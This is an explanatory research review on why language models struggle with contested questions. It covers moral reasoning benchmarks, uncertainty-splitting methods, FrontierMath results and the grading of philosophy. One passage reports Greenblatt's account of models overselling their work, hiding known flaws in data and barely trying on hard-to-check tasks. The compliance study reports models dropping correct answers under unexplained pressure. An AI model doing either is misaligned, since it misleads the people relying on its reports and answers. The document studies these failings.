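Models can list most of the moral considerations that experts list, at least for structured dilemmas that state the facts, so the evidence no longer supports reading MoReBench's scores as a sign that models don't know the relevant considerations. An answer can also lose points just for following a different line of reasoning, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that a model gets 30% of its moral reasoning wrong.

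Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether even a score of 60% is below human level. The check for bias between conclusions offers a rough comparison. The experts' high-quality reasoning, at around 500 words, scored 53–55. The models' thinking traces were about as long and averaged 55.0, while their final answers were longer and averaged 72.3. These results make it hard to treat the original scores as evidence that models reason worse than experts. They don't show that models reason better, because the experts covered only 30 dilemmas and may have followed different instructions.

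Zhu and Lazar's more optimistic claim, that models also weigh conflicting considerations well, isn't established either. It rests mainly on the rewritten criteria, which even very small models met. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics can't test whether an argument is logically valid or whether its recommendation follows from it. MoReBench's finding that logical process is the weakest part of models' reasoning is therefore still plausible, but the size of the weakness depends on how the criteria are worded.

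### When models have to choose

Models may also handle a dispute differently when a test makes them pick a side. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that models can give nuanced open-ended answers on topics that divide people, but tend to take a side when researchers use them as judges or debaters. A one-sided verdict in those roles therefore doesn't show that a model can't explain the other side.

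In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models change their answers for good reasons. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each a forced choice between two options, one of which the benchmark counts as correct. They then repeated the questions with a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or a majority of respondents favoured one of the options.

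If a model's first answer was wrong and the note favoured the right one, switching was an improvement. The beneficial compliance rate, or BCR, is the share of these cases in which the model switched. The harmful compliance rate, or HCR, is the share of initially correct answers that it abandoned when the note favoured the wrong one. Their ratio is

A = BCR / HCR

A model with an A of 1 follows good and bad advice equally often, and a higher A means it switches more readily when switching makes its answer right. On factual questions, GPT-4o had a BCR of 20.9% and an HCR of 6.4%, so its A was 3.26.

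The table gives the averages for the nine models with the most strongly worded notes. Kim and Flanigan calculated A for each model and then averaged the results, so models with a very high A strongly affect the average. Dividing the average rates instead would give 1.26 for factual questions and 0.99 for moral ones.

| Questions | BCR | HCR | A, all questions | A, questions where at least seven models first agreed |
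|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 | 0.94 |

Every model had an A between 0.92 and 1.17 on moral questions. Results were less consistent on factual questions, where three of the nine models also had an A below 1, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 24B account for much of the high average.

### Could ambiguous questions be the cause?

Kim and Flanigan's results count against ambiguous questions as the cause of the moral result. If a scenario could reasonably go either way, a model has little basis for preferring good advice to bad, so removing the questions that divided the models should have raised A. Kim and Flanigan kept only the questions on which at least seven of the nine models had first given the same answer, whether or not the benchmark counted it as correct, and A fell from 1.04 to 0.94.

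However, models can agree on a question that divides people, because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar post-training. They can also share mistakes, as Davidson and colleagues found with GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. To remove the questions that people dispute, researchers would need to know how a group of people answered each one.

A may also be near 1 for a simpler reason. Before seeing any note, the models matched the benchmark's answers on only 50.3% of the moral questions, which is about chance. GPT-4o matched 48.6%. In both of the cases that A compares, the model sees a note urging it to abandon its first answer. The only difference is whether that answer matches the benchmark's. If the models' first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, this difference is arbitrary, and the two rates should be about equal however well the models evaluate advice.

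The agreement check doesn't remove this problem. Kim and Flanigan's counts imply that at least seven of the nine models agreed on 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, or 67%. If each model had picked between the two options at random, that many would have agreed on only about 18% of the questions, so the models weren't guessing independently. Yet even on the questions where they agreed, their answers matched the benchmark's only about 51% of the time. The models may share a habit of picking the same option letter, which would give about 50% accuracy because option A was correct exactly half the time. Or something may have gone wrong when the original scenarios were turned into two-option questions. Kim and Flanigan interpret the chance-level accuracy as a sign that models lack a stable reference point for moral questions, but their data can't rule out these other causes.

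How often the models switched answers is better evidence of instability, because it doesn't depend on which answer the benchmark counts as right. The notes made them change about 37% of their first answers on moral questions and about 34% on factual questions (combining right and wrong first answers). So the models weren't much more likely to switch on moral questions. The nine models are fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

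Having the models reason briefly before answering made them less stable on moral questions. On average, the HCR rose from 37.1% to 50.7% and the BCR from 36.8% to 51.0%. Telling them not to conform to outside opinion without evidence lowered the two rates to 16.3% and 17.2%.

MoReBench applied a stronger kind of pressure by replacing three models' own reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite choice. The models changed their decisions in 81–92% of cases, compared with no more than 10% when the expert's argument supported their original choice. Following a good argument is more defensible than deferring to unnamed experts, especially on a dilemma where experts can argue well for either side. But a model's verdict on such a dilemma may then depend on which argument it happens to produce first.

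## Can a model's uncertainty show which cause is at work?

When a language model answers a question, it also assigns some probability to answers it doesn't choose. If having too little training text on a question produced a different pattern in those probabilities than having text that disagrees, researchers could tell which one caused the model's uncertainty without access to the training corpus.

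More data would remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so epistemic uncertainty seems to fit the scarcity explanation and aleatoric uncertainty the disagreement explanation.

The fit is poor when a disputed question has a true answer that nobody has found yet. A model that had learned everything physicists have written about quantum mechanics would still divide its probability among the interpretations. Its uncertainty would count as aleatoric, but only in the sense that the existing text can't settle the question. A new experiment might still remove that uncertainty.

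### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Suppose researchers train several models on different samples of the same kind of text. Where the text has little about a question, each model has to guess, and the guesses will often differ. Where the text is plentiful but divided, every model should learn roughly the same split. A standard formula separates these cases:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each model + mutual information between answer and model

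The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, which measures how uncertain the models are individually. The mutual information is the epistemic part, which measures how much knowing which model answered would help someone predict the answer. It is high when the models disagree with one another.

The table applies the formula to three pairs of models. Each pair's averaged prediction is 50% for answer A and 50% for answer B.

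| First model, A/B | Second model, A/B | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first pair could have learned from an evenly divided record. The last pair are certain of opposite answers, as two models might be if each had read only one document. The averaged prediction alone can't distinguish these two pairs.

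However, the formula misses gaps that the models share. If neither model was trained on text about answer B, both may give A with certainty, and then every term is zero. This is a serious problem for contested questions, because a minority account that is scarce in one model's training text is probably scarce in another's.

The computation required is another obstacle. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information for language models because they are so large, and that the formula itself has critics. They use a related method that splits variance instead of entropy. From a single model, they estimate how much an answer's probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different, and treat that as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

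Researchers tested whether uncertainty during reasoning predicts wrong answers to maths and logic problems. The epistemic estimate predicted them slightly less well than the two aleatoric estimates did. This is surprising because each problem had one correct answer, so uncertainty about it should be epistemic. The result is probably due to the researchers calculating the aleatoric estimates from one model's probabilities. A single model can be split 50/50 between two answers either because it had too little training data or because people disagree.

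### Sampling several answers

Semantic entropy, a widely used measure, also needs answers from only one model. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, often ten, with settings that encourage varied answers. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Florence" and "He was born in Florence" count as one answer. The researchers then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy across the groups. A model that gives one answer in ten different wordings should score zero.

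Semantic entropy doesn't show why a model's answers vary. If a model endorses the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics seven times and many-worlds three times, with equal weight on each reply, its semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If it guesses seven times that an obscure poet was born in Turin and three times that the poet was born in Genoa, the score is the same.

The next table shows why a better formula for the same answers wouldn't fix this. It compares two models, one fairly confident and one evenly split, with two records. The last column is the KL term from the loss formula.

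| Split in the record | Model's split | Model's entropy (bits) | Distance from the record (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 100/0 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The more uncertain model is further from the record on the settled question but closer to it on the divided one. An uncertainty score that identifies errors on trivia could therefore pick out the wrong model on a contested question.

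### Comparing a small model with a large one

A larger model can stand in for the missing record. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) found words in a text that a small model was unsure of, then gave the same text to a much larger model. They classed the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the large model was almost certain of the next word, and as "aleatoric-like" if the large model was also uncertain. For example, uncertainty about the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" should be epistemic, while uncertainty about the word after "Vänern is" should be aleatoric-like because many continuations are reasonable.

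They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict these labels from the small model alone. The probe scored above 0.9 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on computer code. The researchers ruled out some shortcuts, for example by comparing only words on which the small model was about equally uncertain. But the high score was on an easier version of the task that left out words on which the large model was moderately confident.

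The result suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about why it is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the probe can detect a shortage of text. The small and large models in each family had the same training data, so the comparison didn't test the effect of having less text. If the shared data lacked a fact, both models would be uncertain, and the method would class the uncertainty as aleatoric-like. On a contested question, the method could mistake a shortage of text for human disagreement. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the large model's knowledge introduce errors into the labels.

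### Feeding a model its own answers

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs neither a larger model nor labels. They picked several next words to which the small model gave high probability. For each one, they built a prompt containing the original text, the word, and then the text again. The model should be more likely to copy the word when it lacks the fact, because the prompt supplies new information, than when it has learned that many continuations are good. The test worked better than chance but much less well than the probes.

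In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a similar method for whole answers, called iterative prompting. Researchers ask a question, put the model's answer in the prompt, and ask again. They then compare how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the second answer didn't depend on the first. The difference is again a mutual information, this time between successive answers.

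Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often. If its second answer is independent of its first, the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB each occur 25% of the time and the mutual information is 0. If it always repeats its first answer, only AA and BB occur, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The method treats the 1-bit result as a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

But a model that has learned both accounts might give B after A and A after B. The only answer pairs would then be AB and BA, and the mutual information would again be 1 bit. A model might also defer to an earlier answer and copy it, as models often did with the unexplained notes in Kim and Flanigan's experiment.

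Iterative prompting has also done badly in practice. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well six uncertainty scores predicted a model's errors. On their scale, 0 means no better than discarding answers at random and 1 means discarding all the wrong answers first. With Qwen3-14B, iterative prompting scored 0.20 on TriviaQA, where most questions have one answer, and 0.01 on AmbigQA, which includes many questions with several readings. The other five scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.39 to 0.54 on AmbigQA. Because iterative prompting did poorly even on TriviaQA, ambiguity can't be its only problem.

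### When more than one answer is right

Most researchers had tested uncertainty scores on questions with a single answer. For *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) built a set of 2,042 questions with several answers each, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. They measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

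For Qwen1.5-7B, the entropy of the first word of each answer scored 71.8 on ordinary factual questions and 64.4 on those with several answers. For mathematics questions, the score fell from 74.2 to 64.5 in the same comparison. The size of the drop varied, and for one version of Mistral the factual score fell only from 69.0 to 68.7. The two groups contained different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the decline. Yang and colleagues concluded that entropy was still useful, as was the consistency of a model's answers across several attempts.

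In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that the uncertainty scores they tested worked well on unambiguous questions but were close to random on ambiguous ones. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues also prove that scores based on consistency or on several models are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

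The form of the questions may explain some of the difference. MAQA's questions ask for every answer, so a model can name Simon Cowell confidently and then go on to Amanda Holden. According to *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), Tomov and colleagues used a version reworded to expect a single answer. With that wording, the valid answers have to compete for probability. Interpretations of quantum mechanics compete in the same way when a user asks which one is right.

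Tomov's group also needed to know how the answers to each question were really divided, so they estimated this by counting how often each answer appeared with the question's keywords in large collections of text. With such an estimate, researchers can measure how far a model's answers are from the written record, which they can't do from the answers alone. But the counts have the same weakness as Kandpal's, because a page that mentions an answer may be rejecting it.

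### Disputed questions

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could identify a small set of yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.50, no better than chance, and a classifier that used activity from a middle layer scored 0.60. The set is small, so these figures are imprecise, but they give no reason to think that semantic entropy can distinguish a dispute from a gap in knowledge.

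The same set is a poor test of how well uncertainty predicts errors. The grading accepted both "yes" and "no" on disputed questions, so a model couldn't get them wrong. The reported accuracies imply that only 18 of the 100 test questions had a single accepted answer, and that Qwen3-14B missed eight of them. Predicting its errors therefore depended mainly on recognising the settled questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.09 at predicting errors on the 0-to-1 scale, while predictors told which questions were disputed scored at least 0.95.

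Adding an estimate of whether a question was ambiguous made the uncertainty scores more useful on the larger datasets. For example, it raised semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA from 0.64 to 0.76. One question asked how many levels *Pac-Man* has, and the dataset accepts both 256 and 21. A predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong, and adding the ambiguity estimate lowered this to almost zero. The estimate was not very reliable, though. It put the chance of ambiguity at 53% for the *Pac-Man* question and only slightly lower, at 44%, for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

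### Clarifying the question

Some methods try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by rewriting the question. If the question is when *The Office* ended, the model first lists possible readings, such as the British and American versions, and then answers each. Variation between answers to different readings counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and variation among answers to the same reading counts as epistemic.

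Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, found that missing knowledge in a model distorts this calculation. A model that has learned only the American date may give it for both versions, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different dates for two wordings of the same question, which creates false ambiguity. When the researchers kept the readings fixed but used a smaller model to answer them, the method often got worse at detecting ambiguous questions, by up to 4.2 points on AmbigQA. An estimate based only on the readings did slightly better on average across three datasets (63.3 compared with 60.9, where 50 is chance).

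This solves a different problem from the one contested questions pose, because Nahum and colleagues exclude clearly worded questions that have several valid answers. Suppose a model divides its answers evenly between the Copenhagen and many-worlds interpretations, and the question has only one reading. Rewriting the question would attribute the full bit of uncertainty to missing knowledge, while comparing several models with the same even split would attribute all of it to the data. The methods disagree because the first treats only unclear wording as aleatoric, while the second includes any division that the models have learned.

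### Disputed facts and new evidence

How a model reacts to a new document might be more informative than how much its answers vary. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,500 facts that don't change, 2,495 that do and 694 that people dispute. It identified changing facts from edits to Wikidata, a public database, and disputed facts from words in controversial Wikipedia articles that one editor had changed and another had changed back.

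Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered each question first without a passage and then with one supporting a particular answer. The table gives the semantic entropy of the answers without a passage and the share of cases in which the model changed its answer to the one the passage supported.

| Model | Entropy: fixed facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts | Switched: fixed facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
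|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 61% | 45% | 60% |

If semantic entropy measured conflict between the answers a model had learned, it should be lowest for fixed facts, but that happened only with Mistral. The paper's second version still concludes that semantic entropy doesn't indicate either a lack of knowledge or conflict in the data. It used a subject's popularity as a stand-in for knowledge and the number of edits as a stand-in for conflict. In Llama 2's answers about changing facts, semantic entropy had almost no correlation (0.003) with how far a passage shifted the answers.

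The way the researchers calculated the score may be part of the problem. An entropy of 17 bits would correspond to about 131,000 equally likely answers, which is implausible for short factual questions. The formula uses the probabilities of exact wordings, which fall with every extra word, so a high score may partly reflect long answers.

Resistance to the passage followed the expected pattern more closely. All three models switched most often on fixed facts, and facts with more edits were harder to shift (a correlation of −0.27 in Llama 2). This would fit the idea that a model is harder to sway when it has several competing answers. But that correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation, and for Qwen2 the difference between fixed and disputed facts was just two percentage points.

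These models also probably had little conflicting knowledge. Without a passage, they correctly answered only 7–13% of the questions about fixed and changing facts. Many of the facts concern obscure subjects, so the models may never have learned them. Pham and colleagues' invented biographies are a better test of what happens inside a model that has learned two rival answers, because the researchers put both answers in the training data.

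### Disagreement among people and among models

If divided opinion makes models uncertain, models should be least certain about the examples that divide people. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) tested this in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* by training 29 models to classify text and comparing the models' uncertainty with the spread of labels from human annotators. Twenty-four of the models were small versions of BERT, an older type of language model, and the other five had about a billion parameters.

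Two of their measures resemble the two parts of the formula above. One is the average entropy of the models' predictions. The other is the entropy of the models' most probable labels, which is high when those labels differ between models. In theory, human disagreement should be more closely related to the first measure, because that disagreement is a property of the data.

The table gives the correlations with human disagreement. The task in SNLI and MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in DynaSent it is to judge whether a text is positive or negative.

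| Task | Models | Average uncertainty within models | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| SNLI | About 1 billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| MNLI | BERT | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| MNLI | About 1 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| DynaSent | BERT | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| DynaSent | About 1 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The first measure has a clearly higher correlation than the second in only three of the six rows, and both correlations are weak almost everywhere. Models often gave overwhelmingly the same label when people's labels were more divided.

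The correlations are low partly because the models were trained on majority labels, which leave out most of the disagreement. When Mickus and colleagues trained on the full spread of DynaSent labels instead, the correlation for average uncertainty in the larger models rose from 0.12 to 0.20, which is still low. The human spread was also a rough estimate, because each text had only five annotators.

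Measures did better, reaching 0.44 on SNLI, when they used the majority label as an answer key, for example by tracking how much probability a model gave that label during training. Measures based only on confidence can't distinguish examples that models consistently get right from those they consistently get wrong, because the models are confident about both. But researchers have no answer key for a dispute without an accepted answer.

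### Confident one-sided answers

A model that confidently gives one side of a dispute produces almost no uncertainty to analyse. If it endorses the Copenhagen interpretation in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is close to zero, and feeding its answers back may change nothing. This could happen because its training data contained too little about the rival interpretations, or because it learned about them in pretraining and then became fixed on one answer in post-training. A 2026 position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so they can't detect an error that the model repeats confidently.

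Uncertainty scores are most useful when researchers already know whether a question is settled or disputed. If a question has one documented answer, high uncertainty suggests that the model hasn't learned it. If researchers know that the record divides 70/30, they can check whether the model's answers divide the same way. Without that information, high uncertainty could mean that the model has learned too little or that it has learned the dispute accurately, and low uncertainty doesn't show that the question is settled.

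## Could the cause be that contested answers cannot be checked?

Scarcity and disagreement both concern pretraining text, while the checkability explanation concerns the training that follows. In post-training, developers can have a model attempt a mathematics problem many times, use a program to compare each answer with the correct one, and adjust the model to make correct answers more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, also works for code, which a program can run and test. But nobody can write a program that marks answers about the ethics of using pigs in medical experiments, or about a policy whose effects won't appear for fifty years.

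### How much a grader can teach

People or other models can still grade answers to such questions, but training on their grades only makes a model more accurate if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are right, and that a grader approves right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Among the approved answers,

share right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

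If training makes the model answer as it did in its approved attempts, this share becomes the new p, and developers can repeat the process. The table starts with a model that is right 20% of the time.

| Grader | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Model right after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Person who can often tell | 90% | 60% | 27% | 65% |
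| Person who can't tell | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Person who tends to prefer wrong answers | 60% | 90% | 14% | 3% |

A grader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones still changes the model, which learns to produce whatever the grader likes, such as a confident tone. In the last row of the table, the model gets worse while the grader approves more and more of its answers. The example is much simpler than real training, and it assumes that a right answer exists. According to the checkability explanation, models do badly on contested questions because the available graders are closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

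### Research mathematics as a test case

In research mathematics, there can be little text about a particular problem even though its answer is easy to check. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists almost entirely of unpublished problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest level, Tier 4, as research-level mathematics. A specialist may need several days to solve one of the harder problems, but the model only has to submit a final answer.

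When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Both figures come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

The two scores are for different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in June 2026 and removed another 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). These changes can't explain much of the rise. A score of 5% meant two or three problems, and even if all of them were among the 31 unchanged problems, the model solved at most 10% of those.

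A leak is another possible explanation, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight of 48 problems across two runs. It solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI (25%) but only three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). GPT-6 Astra missed so few problems that it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones too, provided that Epoch AI still withholds them.

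Open problems are a stricter test, since nobody has published a solution for a model to learn. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 problems from a pool of 652 for their interest and difficulty. All 68 are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

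GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Each model got one attempt per problem, and every model's training data ended before any of the problems had been solved (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI lists 17 of them as solved since, with or without AI. The 3% may understate what the models can discover, because they also had to write their results in Lean, which *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* calls an additional burden.

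The low score shows that being able to check answers isn't enough. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that if p is zero, even a perfect checker has no successful attempts to reward.

### What the results mean for scarcity

Models went from solving almost none of the unpublished Tier 4 problems to solving almost all of them in 14 months, and people can't have written much about those particular problems in that time. This weakens the case that too little training data explains why models fail in general. If a model needed plenty of text about a question to answer it, these problems should have remained among the hardest.

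However, mathematicians have written a great many textbooks and papers, from which a model can learn general methods. Developers can also create new training material by generating problems, having a model attempt them, and keeping the attempts that pass a check. This lets them make up for a shortage of good text in mathematics, but in philosophy someone would first have to decide which attempts were good. Scarcity could still be a serious problem in philosophy, and it may persist because answers there cannot be checked.

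We can't tell from mathematics whether checkable answers or agreement matter more, because mathematics has both. Mathematicians rarely dispute whether a proof is valid once they have examined it. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and could correct most of them because experts can agree on the right answers. If two groups of philosophers each marked 42% of the other's answers wrong, they would have no comparable way to decide which answers to change.

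Even in mathematics, people still have to make some judgements. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten results that OpenAI announced with Lean proofs, points out that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Lean can't check whether a theorem is important, and mathematicians may disagree about it.

Outside mathematics, people can agree on claims that can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog gives examples of things that people know but can't directly verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they have moved beyond the visible universe. He also notes that current models answer that pointless intense pain is bad. No program could check that claim, but hardly anyone who writes about pain denies it. So a model can give the accepted answer without a check when the people who wrote its training text agree.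 People can also disagree about claims that can be checked later, as when economists dispute next year's unemployment rate.

People can also disagree because they have no way to check the answer. Geologists once disputed whether continents move, until evidence from the sea floor largely settled the matter. No such evidence has settled the interpretation of quantum mechanics, so physicists continue to publish on every side. In such cases the training text is divided because nobody could check the answers, so uncheckable answers and human disagreement are different steps in the same process.

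### Poor effort on work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research finds in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that when work is hard to check, models often oversell what they have done, leave out problems and stop early. On the tasks hardest to check, mostly conceptual work and writing, they "seem to barely try at all". He mainly blames reinforcement learning for the overselling, because graders of hard-to-check tasks may reward work that only looks good. He thinks the lack of effort has partly separate causes.

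In one case, Greenblatt had models build a set of questions that take several steps to answer. In the first version, the questions stated the result of one of those steps. When he asked a model to show him some of the data, it presented a tidy sample without mentioning the flaw. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. This resembles the way models leave out known viewpoints until someone asks for a comprehensive answer. Greenblatt says he almost never sees a model raise doubts about the quality of its own work unprompted.

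Most of his examples involve software and experiments, where people would agree on whether the model had finished the job. These examples suggest that models can do badly on work that is hard to check even when nobody disagrees about it. But the tasks were also long, difficult and unlike what most people use these models for, so the cause could be difficulty or a lack of similar training examples. The evidence is one person's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models.

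Greenblatt sees about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check. But he defines these tasks partly as ones on which human experts often disagree, so even if he is right, we won't be able to tell whether the cause is the disagreement or the difficulty of checking.

### Whether people can recognise good philosophy

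Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal proofs can't easily evaluate. Whether work counts depends on how people can test the result, not on how they arrived at it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith suspects that philosophy is especially hard to evaluate. Developers can't wait fifty years to grade a model's long-range forecast, but they can grade its forecasts for next month and hope that the skill carries over. Ethics has no similar questions whose answers soon become known. He still expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do philosophy the way people do. He worries more about whether they will, since there may be no objectively correct method for training to lead them towards.

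Graders also have trouble noticing what is missing. A grader reading a defence of the Copenhagen interpretation can check each claim about physics and approve them all. To penalise the answer for being one-sided, the grader has to know about the many-worlds interpretation and think of it while reading. That is easy for a famous dispute but hard for an obscure one, so training could correct a model's false statements without correcting its omissions.

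Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, doubts that people can reliably recognise good philosophy. His example is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds a thousand dollars, and a closed box holds a million only if a reliable predictor predicted that you would take the closed box alone. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Dai thinks this is a mistake, since people who take only the closed box usually end up richer.

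If he is right, philosophers who grade a model's answers to this problem belong in the last row of the table. Dai also worries that a model might learn good philosophy in pretraining and then lose it in post-training, because developers reward arguments that look good to users. But the philosophers who take both boxes could make the same complaint about him. The disagreement over Newcomb's problem shows that at least one large group of clever people judges these arguments badly, but not which group.

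### Getting to answers without a check

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. In a guest post for Forethought, a research organisation, he gives odds of maybe 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that humans acquired philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, even though evolution selected them for reproduction, not philosophy. Developers would aim at clear thinking more directly than evolution did, so they should be able to do at least as well.

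One could object that people know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes. He replies that this can't explain knowledge about the nature of time, and that facts about attitudes would be easier for an AI to find out because they can be verified. A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes people have knowledge on disputed questions. His uncontroversial examples, such as the stars, don't show that they do. He also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability, but accepts that others dispute it and invites readers to substitute their own example.

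He describes two ways to train such an AI. In the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on graders recognising philosophy that is better than their own. Davidson and colleagues found that models could recognise invented facts before they could produce them, which is mildly encouraging, but those facts were in the training text.

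Repeating the process strengthens whatever tendency the graders have. In the table, five rounds raise the model from 20% to 65% if the graders lean towards right answers and lower it to 3% if they lean towards wrong ones. Grading the reasoning alone may also favour neither side. MoReBench scored expert arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets got almost the same marks. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case the ladder needn't lead to one answer.

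The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. Developers would compare the AIs on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask the most accurate one about philosophy.

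This approach tests the method because the answer can't be checked. It works only if good reasoning in science is also good reasoning in ethics, which Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges may be false. The right moral view may also depend on starting intuitions that science never tests.

Developers also can't use the plan to choose between methods that do equally well on the checkable questions. Suppose one AI prefers theories with the simplest laws and therefore favours the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, while another prefers theories with the fewest unobservable things and rejects it. The interpretations of quantum mechanics broadly predict the same experimental results, so the two AIs could get identical scores in physics. Developers could then choose between them only if the two preferences led to different scores in another field.

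### Whether moral truths fit together

Reasoning can fill gaps in a model's training text only if the truths in a subject support one another. Queloz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single x. Someone who knows that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. If a model's training text left out the fact about the column, the model could work it out from the others.

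Queloz doubts that this works for values because of value pluralism, the view that values such as honesty and kindness don't reduce to a single value. These values can conflict by their nature, and people have no common scale for weighing them and no general rule for ranking them. The fact that honesty and kindness both matter therefore doesn't settle whether to tell a dying man that his business has failed. If the training text doesn't cover the case, the model can't derive the answer as it could with the grid.

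A conflict between moral considerations also doesn't always mean that one of them is mistaken. If two maps put a city in different places, at least one is wrong. But if honesty is a reason to tell the man and kindness is a reason to stay silent, both reasons may be sound, and whoever decides may reasonably regret what they had to give up. Training a model to remove every conflict from its moral views could therefore make those views less accurate.

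Each premise can be challenged, and whether ethics forms a system is itself contested. Utilitarians, for example, deny that there are several basic values, because they hold that only well-being matters in the end. If they are right, moral truths follow from one principle and facts about how actions affect well-being, and a model could in principle work them out.

Conflict between values doesn't show that moral truths contradict each other. "Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "kindness counts against it" can both be true, just as a house can be both cheap and badly built. The difficulty is in deciding from these statements whether to tell him. That difficulty is enough to support Queloz's conclusion about filling gaps, but it makes the moral landscape incomplete rather than inconsistent.

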